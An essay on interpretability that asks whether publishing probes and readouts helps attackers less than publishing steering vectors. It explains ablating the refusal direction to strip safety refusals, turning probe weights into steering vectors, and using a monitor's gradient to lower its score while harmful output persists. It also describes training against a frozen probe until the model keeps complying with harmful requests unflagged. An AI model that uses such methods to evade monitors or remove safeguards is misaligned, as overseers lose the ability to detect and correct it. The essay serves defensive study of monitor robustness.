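# Is reading a model's internals less dual-use than steering them?

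## Reading and writing inside a model, and the claim that reading is safer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. For large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have built tools that read and tools that write. A reading tool takes the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer and returns a score or a description, such as a score for deception. A writing tool changes those numbers while the model runs, which changes the answer. Safety researchers build both kinds, but a writing tool that makes a model more cautious can often make it less cautious when run in reverse. That is a reason to prefer tools that only read, if they do avoid this problem.

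### Activations, directions and readouts

A language model splits text into small units called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the layers as reading from and adding to one shared channel, so that information from an early layer stays available to later ones.

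A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some concept varies. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. Suppose the average activation on text about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from zero to that point is then a candidate for the "cat direction". Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so the model is probably processing something about cats only in the first case. Researchers usually use a mean difference, the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of text have in common.

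Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. They list counterexamples in which a model stores information along curves or spreads it over several interacting subspaces. For many concepts that interest safety researchers, though, the approximation works well enough to build tools on.

The general name for a reading tool here is a readout: any function that takes activations and returns a score or a description without changing them. The most common readout is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a labelled concept. A linear probe scores by a weighted sum,

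score = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The cat example is the same calculation with b set to zero.

Very simple probes can be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The team built a probe from the mean difference between pairs of short dialogues, such as one where the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one where it answers "no". The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, even though none of the examples used to build it needed to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

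A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. This matters a great deal for control but hardly at all for detection, because a detector can rely on a signal that doesn't cause the behavior it detects.

An anomaly detector is a readout without a labelled concept. It scores how far a new activation departs from a baseline of activations from normal operation, so it can flag a problem that nobody thought to label. Either sort of readout becomes a monitor when someone runs it during use or training and uses its score to trigger a flag, a block or a human review. A monitor can stop an answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the computation that produced the answer.

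### Steering, ablation and the refusal direction

Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of the activations that lies along a direction, so that the model can no longer make use of it. Whoever knows one direction can thus strengthen a behaviour or suppress it. This is the steering–ablation symmetry, and the standard example of it is refusal.

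Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that they could remove to stop it refusing most of the harmful instructions in a standard set of 100, or add to make it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the removal had not simply broken them.

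The same team had previewed the work in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). In those early experiments, they chose each direction only by its effect when removed, but adding it also induced refusals. They made no claim about what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something people have no name for.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) later confirmed the two-way effect in a routine check, where removing the direction lowered the refusal rate and steering along it raised the rate. Removing the direction left the model's probability of choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction controls the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

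Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether all refusals are alike. A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and several pairs were close to a right angle. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and only the style of refusal differed. Removing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

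So the "refusal direction" is one of several directions that control refusal, and the symmetry between strengthening and weakening refusal is looser than the 2024 title implies. The symmetry still holds for safety refusals, which matter most for misuse, because a single vector can increase or decrease them. A developer who wants a more cautious model and an attacker who wants a compliant one therefore need to know the same vector.

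### Dual-use as a comparison

A dual-use technology can be used for both harmful and beneficial ends. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". For example, the results of *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering across many behaviours, could help build "watchdog" classifiers that detect a model drifting into an unsafe state. They also show that an adversary with access to the activations can induce dangerous behaviour without retraining the model.

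As a yes-or-no label, however, "dual-use" applies to nearly everything. In *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, Marius points out that even a kitchen knife is also a weapon, so what matters is the balance between the two uses. Research into walls mostly helps defenders, while research into the capabilities of viruses mostly helps attackers. He argues that interpretability favours the defender if people use it correctly, though some tools favour the defender more than others. He worried that interpretability would speed up the development of more capable AI, not that criminals would misuse it, but the comparison applies equally to misuse.

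On this view, how dual-use a published tool is depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, compared with what a defender gains. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* judges on this basis that its publication added no new risk, since others had already shown that a little further training undoes a model's safety training. An alarming tool can thus add little to an attacker's options. A modest-looking readout could add a good deal if it guards a deployed system, because an attacker who studies it learns what the guard looks for.

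The claim that reading is less dual-use than steering therefore means that publishing a readout helps attackers less, relative to how much it helps defenders, than publishing a steering vector does.

### The claim in its strongest form

Reading a model's activations with a probe does not change them, so the model produces the same text with or without the probe. On this argument, publishing a probe lets others measure the model but not control it, whereas anyone able to add a published steering vector to the activations can change what the model does. The probe is still useful to defenders, because it can raise an alarm before a harmful answer is complete.

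The argument that reading is safer is stronger because a model can contain information it doesn't use. If later layers ignore a concept, knowing where it sits need not let anyone control the model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) offers the most direct support. The study followed models of several sizes through training and measured how well probes could read concepts and whether steering along the same directions had any effect. Probes read the concepts well almost from the start, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 at every size. Steering had no effect in 43 of the experiment's 48 cells, and in four early cells it backfired.

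That is a striking separation, but most of it concerns models partway through training, and an attacker normally has a finished one. The study also found that by the end of training, directions found by probes can be used to change behaviour, though only weakly. It suggests that larger edits, or directions chosen for their causal effect, might steer better. The results show that a good readout doesn't necessarily give good control over behaviour, but they don't rule out that it could help someone looking for a way to steer the model.

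### Two objections

The conversion objection holds that a probe can become a steering direction. A linear probe's weights w form a vector in the same space as the activations, so someone can add that vector to the activations instead of using it to score them. Barez and colleagues name the weight vector of a trained linear probe as one standard source of steering vectors, and they credit Giulianelli and colleagues with showing as early as 2018 that a trained probe can steer a model. Refusal is again a clear example, because a researcher can use the same vector to measure how strongly an activation points along the refusal direction or to push the activation along it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) observes that probe-like techniques are increasingly used for control as well as diagnosis.

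The strength of this objection depends on how often the best direction for reading a concept also affects the model's behaviour, which is an empirical question. The objection is also weaker for some reading methods than for others. An anomaly detector, for example, measures how far activity is from normal without identifying a concept, so it provides no obvious direction for steering the model toward a chosen behaviour.

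The gradient objection does not depend on such a direction. Most readouts are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in each activation would change the score. These rates of change form the gradient, which optimisation algorithms follow to raise or lower a score. Anyone with a differentiable readout, whether a probe or an anomaly detector, can therefore search for changes to the input, the activations or the model itself that produce the score they want.

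Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LATENTQA*, give a benign example of a reading tool that can also steer. They trained a second language model, a decoder, to answer plain-language questions about the activations of a first. It beat linear probes by 32.2 percentage points on average at extracting facts about a subject. They then chose an answer they wanted the decoder to give, such as that the first model was not biased, and used the decoder's gradient to adjust the first model until that answer became likely. This reduced stereotyped responses and controlled the sentiment of the text, without training the decoder further for the task or extracting a steering vector from it.

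Gradient training against a probe can also lower the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when the probe was frozen, meaning it was held fixed during training, the training loss could fall to zero while the model went on complying with harmful requests. The attacker, or an unlucky developer, then has a monitor that no longer detects what it was built to detect.

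The two objections should be treated separately because evidence against one may not affect the other. If probe directions turned out to be useless for steering in every model, the conversion objection would fail, but the gradient would still be available.

### Who has access to what

Both objections assume an attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. An ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot has only query access, which allows them to send inputs and see outputs. Adding a vector to the activations and calculating a gradient through the model both require white-box access. A customer who downloads a published probe for a closed model can't use it, because they can't see the model's activations.

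This favours the defender when the model is closed, because the company that runs it can read its activations while outsiders see only text. The advantage disappears with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Arditi and colleagues point out that white-box attackers have full access to the model and can leave out the developer's built-in instructions. They can also switch off any monitor that came with it, so a probe protects an open model only when the person running it wants the protection.

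White-box access is dual-use, whichever tool someone uses with it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied how models choose which external program to call, such as one that sends an email or makes a payment. According to its ethics statement, an operator with access to the internal states could redirect consequential calls without any sign of it in the model's reply. The same access lets an evaluator test which components affect the choice and inspect signals associated with errors. For this reason, *What Can We Actually Steer?* emphasizes securing model weights and the interfaces that expose activations.

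## How a probe can be turned into a steering direction

Adding a linear probe's weights w to a model's activations sometimes steers the model, but w isn't mathematically guaranteed to be the right vector to add. A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, and converting one into the other properly requires additional information, usually a covariance matrix, which records how much a vector's entries vary and how much they vary together. Anyone who can run the model can estimate this matrix, so the conversion takes an extra step but is still possible.

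### Measuring a concept and changing it

Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as directions in its activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have meant at least three things by this. Some mean that pairs of words differing only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". Others mean that a linear probe can measure the concept. A third meaning is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. It isn't obvious that the same vector should fit all three meanings.

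Their analysis covers the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model has computed an activation h for the text so far, and it stores an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word y is proportional to exp(h · u_y), a formula known as the softmax. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king).

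The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between two output vectors. If every male–female pair of words differs along the same direction g, then g measures the concept in any context. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest viewing g as an ideal probe, because a trained probe also detects whatever correlates with the concept in its training data. For example, a probe trained to detect sex would partly detect French if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men.

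Changing the concept requires adding a displacement d to h. The paper defines d as the difference between the activations for a pair of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding d should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely relative to English ones. Substituting h + d into the formula shows that d · g must therefore be positive, and that d must be at a right angle to the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of sex.

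The measuring direction g may fail that test. Suppose g is (1, 0) for sex and (0.6, 0.8) for French. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the "female" score by 1 but also raises the French score by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the "female" score by 0.8 and leaves the French score unchanged.

To get from g to d, Park, Choe and Veitch use an inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that determines which of them count as being at right angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training doesn't single it out. One can multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, and the model will give exactly the same probabilities, although the angles between its output vectors have changed. The authors therefore choose the rule by its meaning. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female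 and English–French, are at right angles. If a symmetric matrix M expresses this rule, so that the product of g and g′ is gᵀMg′, their theorem says that

d = Mg.

A single matrix M thus converts every concept's measuring vector g into the vector Mg that changes the concept. The right-angle condition follows because the dot product of Mg with another concept's measuring vector is the causal inner product of the two measuring vectors, which is zero by definition. The authors estimated the rule from the model's table of output vectors and tested it on Meta's LLaMA-2. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same construction as an invertible matrix that brings activations and output vectors into a shared space without changing the model's predictions.

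Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it weakens the evidence that the estimated M reflects how the model organises its concepts. A vector converted with a poor M would still change the target concept in many cases, but with more side effects.

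### Why no conversion is automatic

At any layer, a probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number, while a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. Computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, so they look interchangeable.

Steering vectors and probe weights change differently when the units of the activation change. If one entry of the activation is recorded in units a hundred times smaller, a displacement of 2 becomes 200, but a probe weight of 3 must become 0.03 to keep the score the same. In general, when h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into displacements is compatible with every such change, except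 the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Anyone who adds the raw probe weights to an activation is therefore assuming that the ordinary dot product is the right inner product.

Transferring directions between models raises the same issue. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, fit one linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and another map back. They transfer a steering vector by applying the first map, but transferring a probe requires the transpose of the map back.

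The result by Yao and colleagues offers very little protection against converting a probe into a steering direction. They accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. An attacker with an open-weight model only needs a vector that works in that model, even if it doesn't make sense under every possible change of coordinates.

Multiplying a probe w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations also converts it into a displacement, in any coordinates. When an activation h becomes Ah, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The product Σw therefore becomes AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣw, which is how a displacement should change.

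### From the best probe back to the mean difference

The product Σw is useful only if its direction is related to the concept, and for the best linear probe it is. Let Δμ be the difference between the mean activation with the concept and the mean activation without it. Activations also vary within each of these two classes for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the within-class covariance Σ_W describes that variation.

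A good probe keeps the average scores of the two classes far apart and the scores inside each class close together. This amounts to maximising

J(w) = (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀ Σ_W w).

At the maximum, the slopes of J are zero, which happens when Σ_W w is a multiple of Δμ. If Σ_W has an inverse, then

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ,

where ∝ means "equal up to scale". Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

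The overall covariance Σ_h describes all the activations pooled together, so it includes both the variation within the classes and the gap between them. If a share p of the activations contains the concept,

Σ_h = Σ_W + p(1 − p) Δμ Δμᵀ.

Multiplying the best probe by this matrix gives

Σ_h w = Δμ + p(1 − p)(Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ.

The expression in the second bracket is a number, so both terms are multiples of Δμ. Multiplying the best linear probe by the covariance therefore gives the mean difference, up to scale. Sadeghi and Becker derive this from a 2014 result by Haufe and colleagues, who worked on brain recordings.

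Neuroscientists had run into this problem when the weights of their classifiers misled them about which parts of the brain carry a signal. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, a classifier may put weight on a source with no relevant signal to cancel out correlated noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a small example. One brain connection equals the behaviour of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding the two predicts the behaviour perfectly, so the best model gives them equal weight, although the second has nothing to do with the behaviour. The corrected weights show that the second connection's covariance with the prediction is close to zero.

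Another brain-imaging paper, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, describes the classifier as a "backward" model, which infers the cause from the data, and the corrected version as a "forward" model, which describes how the cause shows up in the data. Steering needs the forward model because the goal is to reproduce the change in activations that normally accompanies the concept.

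### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The concept raises the first entry by 1 on average and has no effect on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ_W gives (5.26, −4.74), or (0.74, −0.67) when scaled to length 1, so the best probe points 42 degrees away from the mean difference. The probe gives the second entry a large negative weight even though the concept doesn't affect that entry. The noise in the second entry is fairly similar to the noise in the first, so subtracting it makes the signal easier to detect.

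The probe separates the two classes much better than the mean difference does. Along the mean difference, the classes are 1 standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 for normal distributions. Along the probe, they are 2.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is about 0.95.

The probe is much less suitable as a steering vector. Adding it to an activation lowers the second entry by 0.9 for every unit it raises the first. The concept itself doesn't do that, and the two entries rarely move in opposite directions in this model. If later layers use the second entry for something else, such as the formality of the text, steering with the probe will change that too.

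Multiplying the probe's direction by the overall covariance matrix turns it back toward the difference between the class means. With classes of equal size, this matrix has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the probe's direction, (0.74, −0.67), gives (0.33, 0), which points exactly along the mean difference.

Real probes are less tidy. Activations have thousands of entries and researchers usually have fewer examples than that, so the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get round this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix,

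w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller λ gives more weight to the correction for noise. Many researchers instead train probes by logistic regression, which finds the Fisher direction when the classes are normally distributed and data is plentiful, but can find a different direction when examples are scarce. Multiplying a logistic regression probe by the covariance recovers the mean difference only approximately.

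The conversion doesn't require labelled examples, because w already contains the information from the labels. Anyone can estimate the overall covariance by running unlabelled text through the model, provided that the text resembles the probe's training data. A published linear probe therefore lets them roughly recover the mean difference between its two classes, and Arditi and colleagues used vectors of that kind to control refusal.

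The algebra shows no more than that, and in experiments by Sadeghi and Becker the best direction for reading a model was not the best for steering it.

### Dual steering

The covariance method produces the same vector for every text. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes dual steering, a method with the more demanding goal of changing a concept while disturbing everything else as little as possible. It starts from an accurate probe at the final layer.

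At the final layer, each activation h determines a probability for every word. It therefore also determines an average output vector, φ(h), in which each word counts in proportion to its probability. Ordinary steering with a probe moves the activation in a straight line, h = h₀ + tw, starting from h₀. Dual steering moves the average output vector in a straight line instead:

φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tw.

Adding w is legitimate here because probe weights and output vectors are the same kind of object, a vector that is multiplied by an activation to produce a score.

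Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes three assumptions. The first is that the model turns activations into probabilities with a softmax. The second is that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept at every activation, including those unlike its training data. The third is that the concept factorises. In the paper's example, "father" and "mother" form a pair that differs only in sex, while "friend" is neutral. The concept factorises if the split between male and female is the same in every pair, so that the split can change without affecting the total probability of any pair or of a neutral word.

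According to the theorem, dual steering leads to the activation whose predictions are closest to the original ones, among all activations with a chosen probe score. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the concept factorises, this activation also changes unrelated predictions as little as possible.

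The proof begins with the gradient of the divergence, which works out as φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the closest activation, no small move that keeps the probe score fixed can reduce the divergence. The gradient must then be at a right angle to all such moves, and only multiples of w are. This gives the formula for dual steering. The proof then splits the divergence into

(total probability of the pairs before steering) × (change in the concept) + (change in everything else).

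Setting the probe score determines how much the concept changes, and the total probability before steering is fixed. Only the last term can vary, so minimising the whole divergence minimises the side effects.

This guarantees the smallest possible side effects for a given score, but those side effects may still be large. The guarantee applies only if a closest activation exists. Since φ(h) is an average of output vectors, it can't leave the region they enclose, and a straight line may reach the edge of that region.

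Reversing the divergence does not give ordinary steering a matching guarantee. Park, Nief and colleagues tried to construct one this way, starting from the mean difference between activations for contexts such as "he is the" and "she is the". The calculation is nearly the same, but the first term now contains the total probability of the pairs *after* steering. Steering can lower this term by lowering that total, which moves probability to words outside the pairs. "Father" can then lose probability partly to "friend" and not only to "mother".

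This leakage appeared in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Given a sentence about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and", the model predicted verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering towards the third person moved the probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering moved much of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering also preserved unrelated predictions better for other concepts, including English to French, and in a model that matches captions to images. Ordinary steering sometimes did well, typically when nearly all the probability was already on paired words.

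In practice, the method takes many small steps. At each one, it solves

Cov(u | h) Δh = εw,

where Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current predictions and ε is a small number. This is again a conversion by a covariance matrix, but the matrix now depends on the text and changes along the way. If the model is almost certain of the next word, the matrix contains too little variation to solve the equation, and the authors add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

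Dual steering strengthens the conversion objection in one respect, because it needs no further sample of activations, only the probe, the model's output vectors and the ability to change h. But the theorem covers only the softmax layer, and people often steer at intermediate layers. The assumption about the probe also failed in the paper's tests. At the same probe score, the model typically assigned the concept a lower probability with dual-steered activations than with natural ones, so the probe overstated the change in the model's output.

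### What the conversion needs

Computing a converted vector takes only read access, but using it takes write access, the ability to change activations while the model runs. If a company let customers inspect a model's activations but not alter them, a customer could calculate Σ_h w but could not apply it to that model.

The conversion also depends on the labels used to train the probe, because the vector changes whatever those labels distinguished. A probe for verb tense, for example, gives an attacker a way to alter verb tense. The risk from publishing a probe therefore depends on the concept it detects, and an anomaly detector gives no comparable vector.

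Lastly, the concept has to be close to linear. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering needs only some places where adding a vector has a predictable effect, even if the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept, layer or model. They think the evidence for such places is good. If they are right, a counterexample to the hypothesis protects only the concept in question from being steered this way.

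### Where linearity breaks down

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, criticise the idealised version of the hypothesis. They keep the idea that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop the requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, whatever the inner product. So if a model represents more independent concepts than it has dimensions, no causal inner product can make all their directions perpendicular.

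The paper uses this overlap to explain why one steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. In its account, each prompt has an axis running from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. A steering vector averaged over many examples deviates slightly from this axis, mostly within a plane perpendicular to it. The deviation helps the concept appear if it falls in some sectors of that plane, and delays or suppresses the concept if it falls in others.

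Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the miss but not which sector it falls in, because many combinations of concepts can produce the same difference between two activations. Their experiments with 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods are consistent with this. Not knowing the sector makes it hard to predict how steering will affect a single prompt, although the average tendency remains visible. This unpredictability matters more to a developer who needs every answer to be right than to an attacker who can try many prompts and keep the one that works.

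Linearity fails more directly when concepts are arranged in a circle. Yao and colleagues cite work showing that models represent days of the week and months this way, and that no single direction is enough to describe them. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in almost opposite directions, 154 degrees apart, so no fixed vector can move every day forward by one. A rotation within the plane of the circle could, but the person steering would have to know the plane as well as a direction.

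The covariance conversion doesn't work on non-linear probes because they have no single list of weights to convert. Suppose a concept is present whenever some entry x of the activation is far from zero, in either direction. Activations with and without the concept can then have the same average, so the mean difference is zero and a linear probe does little better than guessing. A probe that uses x² as its score can detect the concept. The slope of that score is 2x, so raising it means increasing x when x is positive and decreasing x when x is negative.

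If researchers publish their labelled examples along with a non-linear probe, anyone with the model may still be able to get a linear direction without using the probe. They can compute the difference between the two classes' average activations, as long as those averages differ. Keeping the examples private would prevent this, but people could still get a direction from the probe's gradient.

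## What a readout's gradient gives an attacker

Some readouts have no weights to turn into a steering vector, but nearly all of them have a gradient. An attacker can use the gradient to work out how to lower a monitor's score, whatever the monitor detects. This matters only if the attacker can compute the gradient and can't switch the monitor off. The attack works only if the harmful behaviour persists after the change that lowers the score.

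### The argument step by step

The gradient objection runs as follows:

1. A readout's score is differentiable in the activations.
2. The activations are differentiable in the model's input and in its weights.
3. By the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps, the score therefore has a gradient in both the input and the weights.
4. Anyone who can compute this gradient can search for changes that lower the score.

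If h is the activation, s the score, x the input and θ the weights, step 3 is

∂s/∂x = (∂s/∂h)(∂h/∂x) and ∂s/∂θ = (∂s/∂h)(∂h/∂θ).

The readout supplies only the first factor in each product. The second comes from the model, and developers already compute slopes of this kind when they train it. Publishing a readout for an open model therefore gives people the only factor they lacked.

Step 2 is slightly more complicated for prompts. A model turns each token into a vector that can change by a small amount, but a user can only replace whole tokens, so the slope only roughly predicts the effect of changing the wording. Activations and weights don't have this restriction because they are numbers that can be changed by small amounts.

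### A probe and an anomaly detector

Suppose a linear probe has weights w of length 1 and flags any activation that scores above 1. An activation that scores 3 must drop by at least 2 to avoid the flag. Adding d to the activation changes its score by w · d, which can't be lower than minus the length of d, so d must have length 2 or more. The smallest change that works is d = −2w. The gradient of a linear probe's score is w at every activation, so the conversion objection and the gradient objection start from the same vector.

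A change of 2 is small in a model whose activations at that layer typically have a length of 100, because it is only 2 per cent of that length. But an attacker who can only write prompts can't apply the change directly, and there may be no prompt that produces the activation they want.

An anomaly detector behaves differently. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the normal average μ, relative to the normal variation Σ:

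s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2Σ⁻¹(h − μ), where h is the activation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. The activation (4, 3) is 2 standard deviations from the mean in its first entry and 3 in its second, so it scores 16/4 + 9/1 = 13. The gradient there is (2, 6), so the score falls fastest when an attacker reduces both entries, the second by three times as much as the first.

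This gradient always leads back towards ordinary activations. At (−4, −3) it has the opposite sign, and at the average it is zero, so there is no fixed vector to publish or add. It also doesn't depend on why an activation is unusual. An attempt to get round a model's safety training and a harmless poem in a rare dialect could have the same score, and an attacker could use the gradient to make either look more normal. Following it in the other direction would only make the activation more unusual, so an attacker could use the detector to hide a behaviour but not to choose which behaviour the model produces.

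The anomaly detector therefore largely escapes the conversion objection but not the gradient objection.

### Lowering the score and keeping the harm

An attacker gains nothing from lowering a readout's score if the answer also becomes harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) includes this condition in its definition of a robust detector. Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. To succeed, the attacker must find an altered version that the detector both accepts and mislabels.

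For a language model, the equivalent is a harmful answer that the monitor doesn't flag. The goals of doing harm and avoiding the flag conflict when later layers use the information that the probe reads, because lowering the probe's score will then tend to weaken the harmful behaviour too. If later layers don't use that information, the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

*Lagged Coupling* finds that a good probe may give little control over a model. This is one of the best arguments for probes, but it can also help an attacker. If moving an activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, an attacker can lower the probe's score and still get the harmful result. A probe that is useless for steering may therefore be easier to evade. The effect is weaker when the attacker can only change the prompt, because a new prompt alters many directions at once.

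A defender might try to remove the gradient instead. A monitor that reports only "flag" or "no flag" has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since most small changes leave its answer the same. But anyone who holds the probe still has the underlying score, and an attacker without it can learn which changes make a flag less likely by measuring how often the monitor flags similar inputs. Adding random noise to the score doesn't remove the gradient either, because the average score still has one. Both measures only make the gradient harder to estimate. Tramèr also notes that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate, so one that appears to work may only have faced weak attacks.

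The search can still fail, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and following it may lead to a point where the score is still too high but no small change lowers it. When the detector is a deep network, Tramèr describes finding an unrejected input within a fixed distance as intractable. That rules out a practical method that always succeeds, but an attacker needs only one attempt to work.

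### Who can use the gradient

| Who | Can they compute the gradient? | Does it add a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Private user of an open model | Yes, with a published probe or their own | No, because they can run the model without the monitor |
| User of a hosted open model guarded by a published probe | Yes, on a private copy of the model | Yes, because they can't switch off the host's monitor |
| User of a closed model | No | Not directly, even if the developer publishes the probe |
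| Holder of stolen weights | Yes, if they also have the probe or can train a similar one | Little in private use, but more if they attack the developer's own service |
| Developer's own training process | Yes | Yes, if training rewards a low score |

Publishing a probe does the most harm when a company hosts an open model on a website and runs that probe on every request. A user can download the model and the probe, use the gradient to optimize a prompt against the probe, and send that prompt to the website. The user needs white-box access only to their own copy, because the company runs the same model.

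With stolen weights, the gradient matters mainly if the thief wants something only the developer's service offers, such as access to its customers' data. The thief then uses the stolen copy the way an attacker uses the download in the hosted case.

A customer of a closed model may learn something from which requests the service blocks, but this takes many requests, and the company can limit them or close the account.

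The same gradient can cause problems in the developer's own training, without an attacker. If the training objective rewards a low readout score, the gradient can teach the model to lower that score without behaving better, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found with a frozen probe.

### Adding more monitors

Barez and colleagues warn that if the features a monitor relies on become public, attackers may construct inputs that don't activate those features. They recommend several independent safeguards of different kinds, and suggest that developers test a system before release against adversaries who have full knowledge of its safeguards.

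Extra monitors don't always help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats any evaluator as a way of sorting inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart and so must judge the same way. A new monitor therefore improves a set of monitors only if it separates two inputs that none of the others can tell apart. For example, a second probe whose weights are a multiple of the first one's doesn't separate any inputs that the first one doesn't.

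Adding a probe with different weights can force the attacker to make a larger change. In the earlier example, one probe required a change of length 2. Suppose a second probe has weights of length 1 at a right angle to the first, and the activation scores 3 on both. Getting both scores down to 1 requires a change of length √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. With k such probes, all at right angles to one another, the length is 2√k, so a hundred probes make the smallest change only ten times as long as one probe does. Each added probe may also produce its own false alarms. The combined score is still differentiable, so the attacker still has a gradient to follow.

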